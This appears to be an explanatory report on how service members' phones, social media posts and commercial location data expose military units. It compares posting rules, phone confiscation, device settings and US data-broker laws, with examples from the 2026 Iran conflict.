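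The larger obstacle was that Russian units needed their phones to fight. The defence ministry had not given them reliable communications, so they used smartphones to talk to other units, fly drones and correct artillery fire. The military analyst Kirill Mikhailov told Novaya Gazeta Europe that seizing every device would cause an almost total collapse in combat capability.

If everyone breaks a rule, a commander can choose whom to punish. Russian bloggers also feared that commanders would use the law to settle personal disputes and silence soldiers who publicise complaints with their phones, according to an Institute for the Study of War assessment relayed by Ukrainska Pravda (2024).

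It is unclear how quickly the penalties took effect. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that the 2024 law let commanders themselves detain phone users. But The Moscow Times' *Russia Permits Army Commanders to Detain Soldiers Without Court Approval* (2025) describes a June 2025 decree as giving commanders in combat zones that power, which had previously belonged to military courts.

### Israel's automated checks

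Israel lets soldiers and lower-ranking officers give interviews only with their faces obscured or their backs to the camera, according to The Media Line's *New IDF Social Media Policy for Soldiers a ‘Lost Cause’*. The military was worried that they could face legal action abroad. A cybersecurity expert called the policy a lost cause, and Israel Hayom's *IDF's digital security nightmare* (2025) reported that sensitive information was still reaching social media five months after the military had decided to change its rules.

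The Israeli military has developed an AI system called Morpheus, which scans the text, photos and videos that soldiers post publicly. Ynetnews' *IDF deploys new AI system to track soldiers’ social media leaks* reports that the system alerts information security officers when it detects a possible leak, such as a video filmed inside a base. An officer reviews the case and can tell the soldier to delete the post.

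A pilot version monitored about 45,000 soldiers for several months and flagged thousands of cases. Ynetnews did not report how many were false alarms. The military planned to extend the system to about 170,000 active-duty soldiers with public accounts, which could nearly quadruple the number of cases for officers to review. The plan still needed legal approval, and the military acknowledged that it stretched privacy norms.

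Morpheus scans posts in bulk, like the profiling systems in researchers' experiments. It detects a post only after publication, when an adversary may already have copied it. Its first phase covers only public accounts and excludes reservists. A database linking 170,000 soldiers to their accounts would itself be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service.

### European limits on apps

Belgium and the Netherlands restrict certain kinds of apps. After fitness apps exposed soldiers in 2018, Belgium introduced stricter smartphone rules for troops in the Baltic countries. In *Restrictions on soldier's use of smartphones because of fears about Russian espionage* (The Brussels Times), a Belgian colonel admitted that years of awareness work had apparently not been enough.

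The Belgian defence ministry now says it absolutely prohibits the use of apps that share location data near military installations and during operations, according to The Brussels Times' *Sensitive data on Belgian military personnel exposed for months* (2026). The penalty seems mild, since InternetUA's *Бельгія підтвердила заборону геолокаційних застосунків для військових біля баз* (2026) reports only that the ministry notifies personnel who break the restrictions.

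The Dutch defence ministry banned sports and fitness apps in 2018, but it did not add the travel app Polarsteps to its list of forbidden apps until September 2026, after reporters had used it to follow dozens of service members. The list applies to defence devices, according to Dagblad010's *Reisapp Polarsteps mag niet meer op diensttelefoon Defensie* (2026). On personal phones, the ministry only warns people about using the app around military sites. Banning apps one at a time means the ministry has to learn about each leak first, and in both 2018 and 2026 it acted after press reports.

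Britain's defence ministry, by contrast, told Sky News that fitness apps were not an operational threat, which would make it hard for a commander to punish a sailor for using one.

### How many people comply?

Journalists' counts of Strava users do not show whether service members comply with the rules. Reporters found around 4,000 service members who had exercised at sensitive Belgian and NATO sites. However, The Brussels Times' *Thousands of Belgian military personnel share sensitive data via running app Strava* (2026) notes that the activities went back to 2014, four years before Belgium tightened its rules. The 18,599 users in The European Conservative's *Strava Tracks 18,000 French Military Personnel* were active at about 100 sites over two years, and nobody knows how many other people at those sites obeyed the rules.

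A count of apparent violations can also include people who broke no rule. Slayton presents the 1,300 Strava users in Central Command's area as evidence that personnel ignored the 2018 ban, but regional commanders can grant exceptions. The December guidance asked people to turn off geolocation when they didn't need it, and a runner could reasonably think that a GPS watch needs geolocation.

The break in runs at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan is more suggestive, because it began in March, just after the strictest restrictions took effect. Troops may have obeyed an order at first and then forgotten it. But they may instead have stopped running outdoors while Iran was attacking, or left the base for a few weeks.

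Israel's pilot provides the closest thing to a measured rate of noncompliance. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the system flagged at least four cases for every 100 soldiers within a few months. Some soldiers may account for several cases, and some flags may have been mistakes. Even so, many soldiers clearly kept posting material that the military wanted kept offline.

### Are rules about posting worth having?

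Posting rules are most useful for information that soldiers choose to publish and that an enemy would struggle to get quickly another way, such as footage of a missile strike. According to The Daily Wire's *Iran's latest weapon*, Central Command's commander warned that such footage can help show whether a missile hit an occupied building, hit an empty area or missed. An attacker could use this to correct the next strike, so a ban is valuable even if it delays the footage by only a day.

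The same rules do not address data that devices send without their owners noticing, such as the location that a weather app passes to advertisers. The 2018 order and Central Command's guidance are better suited to this problem because they restrict what the phone does, not just what its owner publishes. But they depend on phone settings that may not be fully effective.

Families are mostly outside these rules. The U.S. Navy's *Social Media Handbook* calls online conduct a shared responsibility of sailors, civilian staff and their families, but the Navy can only advise a sailor's parents. The services run family readiness groups that teach relatives about OPSEC, though GAO did not measure whether relatives post less afterwards.

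The Army's social media directives could also push people towards online spaces that are harder to supervise. The December 2025 directive let smaller units keep closed Facebook groups because it did not count them as official. The aircraft carrier's public affairs team had posted squadron details in a private group of this kind.

The 2018 order applies to "DoD personnel" and does not mention contractors. Pentagon officials told GAO they believed they had little authority over contractors outside operational areas. This distinction would not matter to Iran, and the Navy contractor in Manama whose hotel came under attack also used Strava.

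Enforcement varies even within one army. The 2018 order contains no penalty of its own, but the US Army also has a regulation that bars drill sergeants from posting recruits' training, and violating parts of it is punishable under military law, according to TechNadu's *Army’s New Social Media Policy Bans Drill Sergeants from Posting Recruit Training*. Although that rule protects trainees' privacy, it shows that the Army can penalize posting.

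Russia's experience suggests that harsh penalties have a drawback, because soldiers who fear detention may hide a phone or fail to report a leak that their unit needs to know about. Regularly checking soldiers' public accounts and asking them to delete any leaks would probably fix more of them than occasional severe punishments, although no force has published a comparison.

### Publicity and recruiting

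Armed forces also want people to see their members. Recruiters need photos of real soldiers, and relatives want to know what a unit is doing. Under the Pentagon's public affairs policy, officials may withhold information only if publishing it would harm national security or threaten someone's safety or privacy, or if a law or regulation allows them to withhold it.

The Army's December 2025 directive exempted recruiting and marketing, but Sampson reports that recruiting stations were not on the list of authorised social media accounts the following summer. The command responsible for recruiting keeps its accounts. Bases had also used social media for traffic and safety warnings, so their followers may now have to look elsewhere for urgent information.

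Closing thousands of pages means fewer people can publish something careless, but the Army may publish just as much, because public affairs staff will keep photographing units and sending the material to larger accounts and official websites. The Army says this will bring it a much larger audience. An adversary with software that reads captions may find a few central archives more convenient than thousands of neglected Facebook pages.

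The content of the captions therefore matters more than the number of accounts. GAO suggested that the Pentagon reconsider publishing service members' photos, names, ranks and deployment status. If captions left out names and units, recruiters would still have the pictures, but soldiers' parents would be disappointed and the stories would be less useful to local newspapers. An adversary could still identify some of the people with face recognition, but would need another picture with a name attached.

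## Can service members protect themselves by staying offline?

Service members could try to leave no data for anyone to collect, rather than rely on rules about what to post. This digital abstention can mean living without a smartphone or online accounts, giving up particular apps, or handing in devices for the length of a mission. People who live without a smartphone mostly want to stop strangers from finding or profiling them personally, while a soldier who leaves a phone in a locker before a three-day patrol is mainly protecting the whole patrol's location.

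Military writers call the problem "ubiquitous technical surveillance". The Washington Times (2026) uses the phrase for the data trail that smartphones produce, while others also include cameras, payments and travel records. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said in a May 2026 speech that on a battlefield a digital footprint "generates a grid coordinate for a precision munition". However, ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with security clearances, argues that nobody can opt out of the digital environment and stay secure.

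### Living without a smartphone

Someone who has never owned a smartphone has no advertising ID, so no free game can put their location into the bidstream. They don't appear on Strava's leaderboards, and someone posing as a girlfriend cannot message them on WhatsApp. Language models also have less data about them to analyze. Lermen and colleagues' system rarely matched Reddit users whose posts had little in common, and it could not have matched someone who had never posted.

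But many records don't depend on a phone. One broker in the Duke study drew on housing and utility records, so a sergeant can get into a broker's files by renting a house. The word "data" comes from the Latin for something given. In *Exiting the captaverse*, the criminologist Janos Mark Szakolczai (2023) proposes "capta" instead, because companies and governments often take the information, even when people refuse to give it.

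Relatives and strangers also add to the data about a service member. *Intervening in the Attribution Chain* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Christopher Moede, who develops training for special operations units, describes a soldier leaving for a mission. The soldier's spouse takes a last family picture, and the soldier then walks through an airport, checks a phone and buys a train ticket. Social media, cameras, payment companies and travel databases may each record part of this, and leaving the phone at home would prevent only some of those records.

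Moede's main historical example is the attempted murder of the Russian defector Sergei Skripal in England in 2018. Investigators identified the Russian military intelligence officers responsible using travel records, street cameras and irregularities in their passports. The officers were professionals travelling under false names, and an ordinary soldier has far less help in hiding.

Adversaries can also watch a base without relying on its members' own devices. *The Evolution of Secrecy* (Lopes, 2024), a student paper from the Canadian Forces College, describes a hypothetical adversary that places cameras with face recognition and long-range microphones outside a Canadian base. The adversary also collects the social media accounts of workers' families to learn who is in charge. The paper presents this as a possibility and does not report that anyone has done it.

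Staying offline also can't remove data that already exists. Small Wars Journal (2026) relays the argument that exposure makes people easier to detect long after it happens. Someone who deletes every account on joining the army at 20 may leave behind six or seven years of posts, and their parents' photos may go back further. The location database that Broker 8 described to the Duke researchers covered three years. A recruit's location data from before enlistment would eventually drop out of such a database, but not out of copies that customers had already bought.

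Giving up a phone does more to hide a soldier's current movements than to hide who the soldier is, because location data goes out of date faster than biographical details. A record of where a soldier slept last March is little help in finding the soldier tonight, but the names of the soldier's parents and home town remain useful to someone writing a threat or a convincing email.

### Giving up certain apps

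Deleting a few apps is much easier than giving up the phone, and it helps a great deal if those apps reveal location. A sailor without a fitness app won't reveal an aircraft carrier's position by sharing a run on its deck. In Netzpolitik's one-day sample, a phone without the apps that supplied precise locations would have left a much vaguer trail.

Service members rarely know which apps pass their location to brokers, and even the reporters who examined the German location data could not identify them. Suppose a phone has 30 apps, each with an independent 5% chance of passing the phone's location to a broker. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Deleting five apps at random lowers that chance only to 72%.

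Moede objects to app bans for another reason. When a fitness app reveals a location, he writes, organisations ban that app and others like it without teaching people to judge what they expose. He thinks this makes people "compliant, not adaptive". He runs a non-profit institute that promotes such training, so he has a reason to favour it, and he offers no test of whether trained units reveal less. Belgium's years of awareness work give little reason to expect that they do. A ban on the worst apps is at least quick, and an army can impose one while it trains people.

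### Handing in phones for a mission

In January 2020, as tension with Iran rose, the US Army sent 3,500 paratroopers of the 82nd Airborne Division to the Middle East at short notice. Their commanders told them to leave phones and other personal electronic devices behind, according to Joe.My.God.'s *Newly Deployed Troops Told To Leave Phones Behind* (2020), a blog post that quotes Insider's report. A spokesman said this was to protect operational security.

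Leaving phones behind is easier to verify than app bans and settings, because a commander can count the phones in a locker, but nobody can see from a phone's screen everything a weather app has sent to advertisers. It also prevents some tracking that doesn't involve apps, since a phone that never joins a foreign network can't be found through SS7 requests like those in the Gulf.

The US military considered collecting phones again during the 2026 war. *US military may require some troops in Mideast to surrender cell phones* (2026), a Reuters report published by Aaj News, describes a letter that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote to his troops on 28 July. Cooper said Iran was learning the results of its strikes almost in real time from news reports and posts that used footage from troops' phones. He explained that American jamming and other tactics normally make it hard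 for Iran to see where its missiles land, and warned that detailed public accounts could prompt a second, more destructive attack.

Cooper's example was a video that a service member recorded with Meta smart glasses during the attack of 17 July on Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan and posted on Instagram. It showed where and how the service member had run to a bunker. An order that covered only phones would not have applied to the glasses. Taking the phone might well have delayed the post, though, because such glasses normally rely on a paired phone to upload a video.

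The letter called for more attention to operational security but prescribed no specific steps. Two sources told Reuters that some troops in Jordan had heard their phones would be confiscated within days. Ynetnews' *US troops may be ordered to surrender phones* (2026) reported that a third source said commanders were considering confiscation across the region but had made no final decision. On 1 August, The Daily Wire reported that a defence official would not say whether commanders had ordered anyone to hand over a phone. Many troops at established overseas bases could still keep theirs. It is unclear whether the confiscation in Jordan took place.

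Collecting phones would have addressed only part of Cooper's complaint. He also objected to news organisations publishing lists and analyses of what Iran had hit, which reporters can compile from satellite images and official sources. Devices other than phones may also report a unit's position. Senator Ron Wyden's office asked Central Command (CENTCOM) whether government vehicles in the region sent location data to their manufacturers. CENTCOM's *Unclassified responses to Sen Wyden RFIs on mobile phone use* (2026) leaves that question to the individual services, which are responsible for the vehicle contracts.

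### How one phone can expose a unit

A forgotten phone can reveal a military flight even if nobody knows whose phone it is. In 2024 Major General Curtis Taylor, who then commanded the National Training Center in the Californian desert, described a US Army exercise in which Apache attack helicopters got past the opposing side's radar. Commercial phone data still revealed the flight because it showed a phone crossing the desert at about 120 miles an hour, and hardly anything except an aircraft moves that fast there.

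One flight does not show how often phones give units away. Military phones are also easier to notice in a desert training area, which has few civilian phones, than they would be in Kuwait City. In 2020 the colonel who led the centre's opposing force published an image of a battalion's radio emissions as they appeared from about 12 kilometres away. Military radios produce such emissions as well as phones, so a battalion that left every phone at home could still be easy for electronic sensors to find.

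According to an article in Small Wars Journal, Russian surveillance equipment detected a small number of British-registered phones on Ukrainian networks at a military base near the Polish border in 2022, before some 30 Russian cruise missiles struck the base. If so, Russia learned something about everyone there from a few foreign phones. But foreign instructors had used the base for years before the invasion, so Russia had other reasons to attack it. The phones would also have been detectable through the mobile network, without advertising data.

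### The arithmetic of a unit of 100

Suppose a unit of 100 people is ordered to leave their phones behind on a mission. Each person obeys with probability c, and one hidden phone is enough to expose the unit. If each person decides independently, the chance of exposure is 1 − c¹⁰⁰, by the same reasoning as for a ship's crew sharing runs on Strava. The table also gives the results for a team of 12 and a battalion of 1,000.

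| Probability that each person complies | Team of 12 exposed | Unit of 100 exposed | Battalion of 1,000 exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 46% | 99.4% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 11% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 63% |

If each member of a 100-person unit has a 95% chance of following an instruction to stay offline, at least one lapse will almost certainly expose the unit. To reduce that risk to 5%, each member would need about a 99.95% chance of complying. The risk also grows over time. If each member has a 99.9% chance of complying on any one day, and each day is independent, the unit's risk over 30 days is 95%.

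Staying offline can keep a service member from being tracked individually and still leave the unit exposed. Suppose a unit of 100 is ordered to leave phones at home. One soldier complies, and each of the other 99 has a 99% chance of complying. Advertising data from the mission won't include her phone, so nobody can use it to follow her home. But there is still a 63% chance that someone else exposes the unit, which could lead to a missile strike that hits her too. If she also had a 1% chance of lapsing, the risk of exposure would be less than half a percentage point higher.

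The model overstates the risk in one respect, because many lapses go unnoticed. A hidden phone may stay switched off, or may not appear in the data the adversary has. If an adversary notices only one in five lapses, the unit's risk at 99% compliance is 18% instead of 63%. A single phone may also mean little to an observer who has no reason to connect it with soldiers.

The least realistic assumption is that soldiers comply independently of one another. They copy each other, share a sergeant and hear the same bad news from home. Suppose everyone obeys on nine missions out of ten, but on the tenth discipline breaks down and each person has only a 90% chance of complying. Average compliance is still 99%, and the unit still averages one lapse per mission. But the chance of exposure on a given mission is only about 10%, because all the lapses fall on that tenth mission. About ten phones then appear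 in one place, and an observer can recognise ten phones as a unit much more easily than one. Something similar may have happened at Makiivka, if Russia's account of the strike is right.

Habits can also raise the risk. If the 100 soldiers hand in their phones but always let one of them keep a phone for emergencies, compliance is again 99%, yet there is a phone on every mission. Commanders should therefore care less about average compliance than about whether anything, such as an unreliable radio, gives somebody in every unit a reason to break the rule.

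Checking for phones would help more than lecturing troops again. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has sought technology that shows soldiers on foot the radio signals around them in real time, partly to help them follow rules about their own transmissions. A patrol with such equipment might notice a forgotten phone before the enemy did, although the equipment would not detect a phone that is switched off.

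### Can a missing phone be a clue?

Some military writers argue that staying offline can itself attract attention. Moede writes that "avoidance itself is its own observable signature" and recommends trying to look unremarkable rather than invisible. Christopher Maier made a similar argument while he was the US assistant secretary of defence responsible for special operations. He said that forces should expect adversaries to see them and should have a digital footprint that gives an adversary no reason to look more closely, DefenseScoop reported.

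In 2026, the Pentagon requested proposals to address this risk, writing that adversaries could map sensitive sites from concentrations of phones or from "periods of inactivity", according to Military Times' *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated personalities for decoy cellphones* (2026). The Pentagon added that departures from a routine could reveal a mission in preparation or an important visitor. Lopes similarly argues that unusual peaks and lulls in a base's encrypted internet traffic could show when the base is on alert.

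None of these sources describes a case in which an adversary found a unit because its phones were missing. The closest public example comes from Le Monde, whose reporters noticed gaps in running records at Brest, suspected that submariners were on patrol, and found some support for the guess. Journalists can therefore learn something from a gap in a person's activity, at least when the person was active before and after it and used an app at a known base.

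How much silence reveals depends on how common it is. Someone who has never appeared in a broker's location data hardly stands out, because most people don't appear in it either. Suppose that a dataset covers 20% of the adults in a town, that one adult in 100 is a soldier, and that every soldier stays out of the data. The chance that a missing person is a soldier is:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.80) ≈ 1.2%

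Learning that a person is missing from the data barely changes the observer's estimate of the chance that they are a service member, which was 1% beforehand. Absence would reveal more where almost everyone leaves a record. A 25-year-old at an embassy reception who has no phone, no social media and no photos online might well seem odd.

A phone that suddenly disappears from the data is a better clue, but people also change phones, reset advertising IDs and delete apps. The strongest clue is a group of phones that disappears together. Suppose an observer normally sees 40 phones at a base and loses about two of them on an ordinary day. If 30 disappear in one day, coincidence is unlikely. The broker may have lost one of its data suppliers, but the observer can check for that by looking at phones in the nearby town. If those are still in the data, something has probably happened at the base.

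Even then, the observer knows only that people may have left or handed in their phones, not where they went. A commander who collects phones just before a raid could reveal its timing but still hide the route and target, which will usually be worthwhile. The commander could also collect phones at irregular times when nothing is planned, so that an observer who has seen several false alarms may ignore a real one. But each false alarm leaves the troops out of contact for another few days.

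As an alternative to phone silence, the Pentagon wants small boxes that generate phone signals for invented people with realistic daily routines, so that software cannot tell them from real users. Each box must weigh less than two pounds, run for up to 36 hours, and imitate at least two people, eventually four or more. At four people per box, replacing the phones of a 100-person unit would take 25 boxes.

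Military Times notes that similar deception worked in 1941, when Japan used decoy radio signals to persuade American analysts that its fleet was at home while it sailed towards Pearl Harbor. Fooling people who listened to radio traffic was easier than imitating the sleep, shopping and commuting of 100 individuals would be. The request calls for a design concept first and a prototype only in the second phase. A box that only connected to phone masts would not appear in advertising data, so a broker's customer would still see 100 phones disappear from that data.

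### What abstention costs

The clearest drawback of staying offline is lost contact with families. Many American troops in the Middle East send occasional messages to assure relatives that they are well, and two of Reuters' sources said that talk of confiscating phones had made some families anxious. Those families had spent months reading Iranian claims of deadly strikes. By late July the war had killed about 18 American service members and wounded more than 600. Silence may be easier to bear for relatives who know that the phones are locked away, so commanders have good reason to tell families about a ban, even though the enemy may learn of it too.

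Losing contact with family can also make deception easier. Russian forces sent Ukrainian families false texts saying their sons had died, and sons who answered the calls that followed could give away their position. Soldiers without phones would have avoided that risk, but they could not have told their parents they were alive.

Research on deployment offers a little guidance about morale. Carter, Loew and colleagues surveyed 193 married male US soldiers for a 2011 paper on communication and post-traumatic stress. Among soldiers with happier marriages, those who had exchanged more letters, parcels and emails with their wives during deployment had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress afterwards. Among those with unhappier marriages, more of this contact was associated with more symptoms. Phone and video calls showed a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant. The survey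 can't show that the letters caused the difference, but it suggests that slower forms of contact have some value when phones are unavailable. The 82nd Airborne planned to set up call centres for its paratroopers in 2020, which would have allowed some live contact without personal phones.

Keeping service members offline could also make recruiting harder. The Associated Press reported that in US Army surveys from 2022, young Americans named leaving friends and family as one of their main reasons for not enlisting, after fear of death and worry about post-traumatic stress. The surveys did not cover phone bans, so they don't measure how many applicants a ban would deter. A short ban during a dangerous mission probably matters little to someone deciding whether to join, but having to live without a smartphone for an entire career would matter more. An army that accepted only recruits with no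 digital past would have very few young people to choose from.

Evidence on daily administration is even more limited. Banks often send login codes to a customer's phone, and a soldier who can't receive one may be unable to pay rent or notice a fraudulent charge. Over a nine-month deployment, this could cause the sort of money trouble that foreign recruiters look for. Service members can set up automatic payments or give a partner authority over an account before they leave, but the 82nd Airborne's paratroopers had little time to do so because they deployed at short notice.

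Straight Arrow News' *Troops are posting videos of Iran strikes* points out that confiscation could also cut the public off from a source of unfiltered information about the dangers service members face. The Pentagon often declined to comment on Iran's claims about attacks, and Democratic lawmakers were still asking for details of the damage to American bases. A soldier's video can help an enemy correct its aim, but it can also show voters that a base lacked adequate shelters. Unlike a permanent ban on filming, holding such footage back for a few days would preserve it for an investigation while removing most of its value to an enemy planning the next strike.

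## Can device settings and data laws cut off the supply?

Service members who keep their phones can still reduce the data those phones send out, and governments can restrict who may buy it. In 2026, American lawmakers focused on one setting, the advertising ID. The National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which advises the US government on defending its networks, have for years recommended turning it off.

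### What turning off the ID does

On an iPhone, an app must ask permission to read the advertising ID, and the user can refuse all such requests at once. On Android, the user can delete the ID. Either way, an app that looks for the ID gets the same row of zeros it would get from any other phone with the ID turned off.

If the sergeant with the free game does this, the game still sends a bid request at lunchtime, including the phone's location if the game has permission to read it. But a broker can no longer use the ID to connect that point with the morning weather check or the phone's overnight location. The setting hides a person's pattern of life better than it hides activity at a base, because the point on the base is still in the data.

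*US military turns off location trackers on devices*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes Zach Edwards, co-founder of the privacy company Decryptads, calling the change "definitely a positive thing." He said it would keep the phones' locations out of the bulk data many vendors sell, but warned that companies could still track people by combining technical details about a device with network or location data.

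This works better when there are fewer phones to tell apart. Suppose a broker's data contains 2,000 phones at a base, all without an ID. One phone in 40 is a certain model with a certain software version, and one in five uses a certain mobile operator. About ten phones at the base will match both details, compared with about 5,000 in a city with a million phones. These details rarely identify a phone on their own, but with only ten candidates, one more clue, such as the internet address of a home connection, may be enough.

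An email address is a stronger link. If the sergeant logs in to two apps with the same address, their companies can match the accounts without an advertising ID. A person's routine can also connect old records to new ones, as Tournier and de Montjoye's experiment with call records showed. Turning off the ID makes tracking more expensive and less certain, and it works best against buyers who rely on ready-made trails.

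### What the armed forces turned off, and when

In April 2026 Wyden's office asked U.S. Central Command whether the advertising ID was disabled on all government phones in its region. The command answered yes, but explained that it had turned off a setting called "Personalized Advertising". A second item, "Ad Targeting Information", was still active, and users could edit it. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's IT, was testing a way to disable that item.

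Lawmakers took this to mean that the ID was still active on government phones. They may well be right, but the command did not mention the ID in its explanation. On iPhones, the setting for personalised advertising controls the advertisements Apple sells, while a separate setting controls whether other companies' apps can request the ID. An administrator could turn off the first and wrongly believe the phone was protected.

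Other parts of the military then described their settings in memos that Senator Ron Wyden's office (2026) released in September. The Army wrote on 8 July that it disabled the ID on its Windows, Android and Apple devices. The Navy's memo of 22 July covered government devices and managed apps. Special Operations Command said on 28 July that it disabled the ID on all managed phones and had "recently" done so on Windows computers.

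The Air Force replied on 18 August that it was enforcing the setting on iPhones and iPads, and had disabled tracking and advertising identifiers on Windows and Android devices. The work began on 23 July and took four days. Wyden and Harrigan pointed out that the work came after Congress had asked for the memo.

The Army's memo gave no start date, but the Army told Reuters that it had blocked the IDs on Windows computers since before 2021 and had disabled them by default on phones only "since at least February 2026". The Army therefore protected computers first, although phones reveal more because they move with soldiers far more than desktop computers do.

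The Army and Navy memos also mention mobile application management, which lets an employer control work apps without necessarily controlling the whole phone. On a personal phone, it can protect the sergeant's work email but can't stop the free game from reading the advertising ID.

### Why was data from bases still on sale?

On 4 September Wyden and Harrigan asked the Pentagon's inspector general to find out why companies were still selling location data from military sites. They suggested three explanations. Some parts of the military might not have fully disabled the ID, or might have done so only recently. Brokers might be recognising phones by other means. Or all the data now on sale might come from personal phones that service members and contractors bring to work.

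More than one explanation could be true, and the dates in the data would help tell them apart. Changes made in late July can't remove June records, and TechRadar's *US military troops can still be hit by targeted attacks* notes that past data remains for sale. If an issued phone's ID still appears in August records, the setting has probably failed. Continuous trails without an ID would suggest that brokers recognise phones another way.

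To tell issued phones from personal ones, the inspector general would probably need a list of the IDs that issued phones had before the change. The lawmakers suggested using location data that government agencies had already bought. Investigators would then not have to pay brokers for more, but they would be searching records of service members' private lives.

In their letter, the lawmakers asked for a reply by 2 October describing what the inspector general would do. No reply appears to be public. The Pentagon told Reuters only that it would respond to the lawmakers directly, so an investigation may have begun without an announcement.

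### Why personal phones are harder to protect

The armed forces had about 568,000 wireless lines in January 2026 and have roughly 1.3 million active-duty members. Even if every line belonged to a phone carried by a different active-duty member, more than half would have no government phone. Nearly all members presumably have a personal phone, which is more likely than a government phone to contain games, dating apps and a fitness tracker.

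In May, 14 members of Congress asked the Pentagon to make its personnel turn off the advertising ID on any personal phone they took onto a military site or an overseas deployment. The full letter appears in *In letter to DoD, Heinrich Reveals That Foreign Adversaries Are Using Commercial Location Data*, a press release from Senator Martin Heinrich's office. This rule would be easier to check than most, because a sergeant can show a commander the setting in a few seconds. But the sergeant could turn the ID back on afterwards, and the rule would not apply to a spouse's phone at the same address.

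The Pentagon could instead require people to enrol their phones in a management system that locks the settings. That would give their employer some control over a device that also holds family photographs and medical messages. Some people might buy a second phone and leave it unregistered, which would be worse for security than an enrolled phone with a few bad apps.

The Pentagon told GAO that it had limited authority over personnel's personal devices. In their letter, the lawmakers cite a provision of the 2017 defence act on cyber protection for personnel highly vulnerable to attack, and ask whom the Pentagon has designated as high risk. That law allows support for personal devices, so the department already has some authority to help people who accept it. Such support suits a few hundred senior officers better than every recruit.

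Location controls remove more information than the ID setting does. Current phones let a user give an app only an approximate location, which is enough for a weather forecast. An approximate location may still show that the phone is near a base, but not which barracks it is in. Turning location services off stops apps from receiving GPS coordinates, although an internet address can still give a rough position. Neither setting affects the mobile operator's records, so neither would have stopped the SS7 requests in the Gulf.

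The lawmakers also want the Pentagon to replace browsers such as Google Chrome with ones that block trackers and send the Global Privacy Control, a signal that tells websites not to sell the user's data. According to their letter, 12 states enforce the signal. Switching browsers would help on government computers, where people do much of their work in a browser, but it would do little about the free game, because a browser cannot block what another app sends.

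App developers could do the most to protect people who never open their settings. A weather app could ask only for an approximate location, use it to fetch the forecast, and send no coordinates to advertisers. The developer would probably earn less from each ad, which helps explain why such designs are not standard.

### What American law forbids

Two US measures restrict data sales to foreign adversaries. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, which Congress passed in 2024, bars data brokers from providing sensitive personal data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. A company counts as controlled if, for example, people or firms based in one of the four countries own at least 20% of it. Sensitive data includes precise locations, health and financial information, and anything that reveals someone is in the armed forces.

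The Act has no minimum number of records, so a broker that sells even one soldier's details to an Iranian company breaks the law. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the Act and can seek civil penalties. But the Act defines a broker as a company that sells data it did not collect directly from the people it describes, so an app that sells its own users' data may not be covered. The Act also protects people "residing in the United States", so it may not cover a sergeant who has moved to Germany for three years.

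The Justice Department's rule, which took effect in April 2025, generally prohibits Americans and American companies from knowingly selling bulk sensitive data to the same four countries and a few others. It also covers sellers that collected the data themselves. For precise location data, "bulk" means data from more than 1,000 American devices within 12 months.

The rule applies to any amount of government-related data. This includes precise locations inside areas on an official list, and sensitive data that the seller markets as being about current or recent government personnel, including the military. A list called "Active Military Personnel in Alabama" would qualify because of how it is marketed. A file of data from millions of ordinary phones would not, even if some belonged to soldiers, so the rule would cover it only if it met the bulk threshold or included locations in a listed area.

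The rule also covers resale. An American broker that sells this data to a company in, say, Lithuania must make the buyer promise not to pass it on to a country of concern, and must report any violation it learns of. Such a contract is useful if the buyer is honest or has assets that a court can reach, but an intelligence service's front company would sign it and pass the data on anyway.

A front company registered in the United States is even harder for a broker to spot. Many brokers in the Duke study asked their customers few questions, and the rule generally does not treat an American company as a forbidden buyer unless the Justice Department has designated it. The front company would break the law by sending the data to Tehran, but the broker would already have sold the data by then.

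### What the FTC has done about location brokers

The FTC has also acted against individual companies. It restricted Mobilewalla's use of auction data and barred the company from selling data about sensitive places, including military installations. Its order against another broker, Gravy Analytics, includes a similar ban and requires the company to delete old location data unless it obtains consent or makes the data anonymous.

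Unlike the export laws, these orders also restrict sales to American buyers. But each order binds only the company it names, so a broker that has never faced an FTC case can keep selling, and a customer that loses one supplier can look for another. Removing location points inside a base, whether under an order or voluntarily, also leaves the rest of the sergeant's day in the data.

Since January 2026, California residents have been able to use one official website to ask every registered broker to delete their data, and brokers had to start processing the requests in August. The lawmakers want the Pentagon to enrol all personnel who are California residents. Someone stationed in San Diego may legally reside in Texas, though, and so not qualify. The law also doesn't require brokers to delete information from public records, and a request won't reach a broker that has failed to register as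 required.

### What Congress was considering in 2026

Section 1511 of the 2026 defence act already requires better protection of phones for senior officials and people with sensitive duties, including measures against persistent identifiers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The section does not cover an ordinary sergeant's personal phone.

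Representative Elijah Crane proposed that the 2027 act include a test of tools that control what data apps send. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Crane, 2026) would cover contractors and defence-industry employees as well as service members. The tools would have to identify which apps send revealing data, show where it goes, and be able to block it. The amendment applies whether or not the data contains a persistent identifier, so it addresses the possibility that brokers recognise phones without the advertising ID.

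Crane's text also requires the Pentagon to set measures of success before the trial and to verify the results itself instead of relying on the vendor. This is sensible because companies that sell protection have a financial interest in the problem. The chief executive of Cape, which sells privacy-focused phone service, testified at the October 2025 hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Threats and Challenges Posed to DOD Personnel and Operations from Adversarial Access* (2025). Crane submitted the amendment in June, and it is unclear whether the House adopted it.

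The House adopted by voice vote a block of amendments that includes two related reports, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. One would assess the risks to military personnel from platforms controlled by foreign adversaries, and the other would examine AI-powered attacks and scams, including adversaries' use of AI for surveillance and targeting. The reports would inform Congress but would not stop the sale of data. Another amendment in the block would end any pilot programme in the act within two years, which would limit Crane's trial if it became law.

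Harrigan won committee approval for five amendments in June. The ones he highlighted in Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) concerned military repairs, a nuclear reactor for the Pacific, Chinese optical fibre and shared ammunition. None of these would affect location data.

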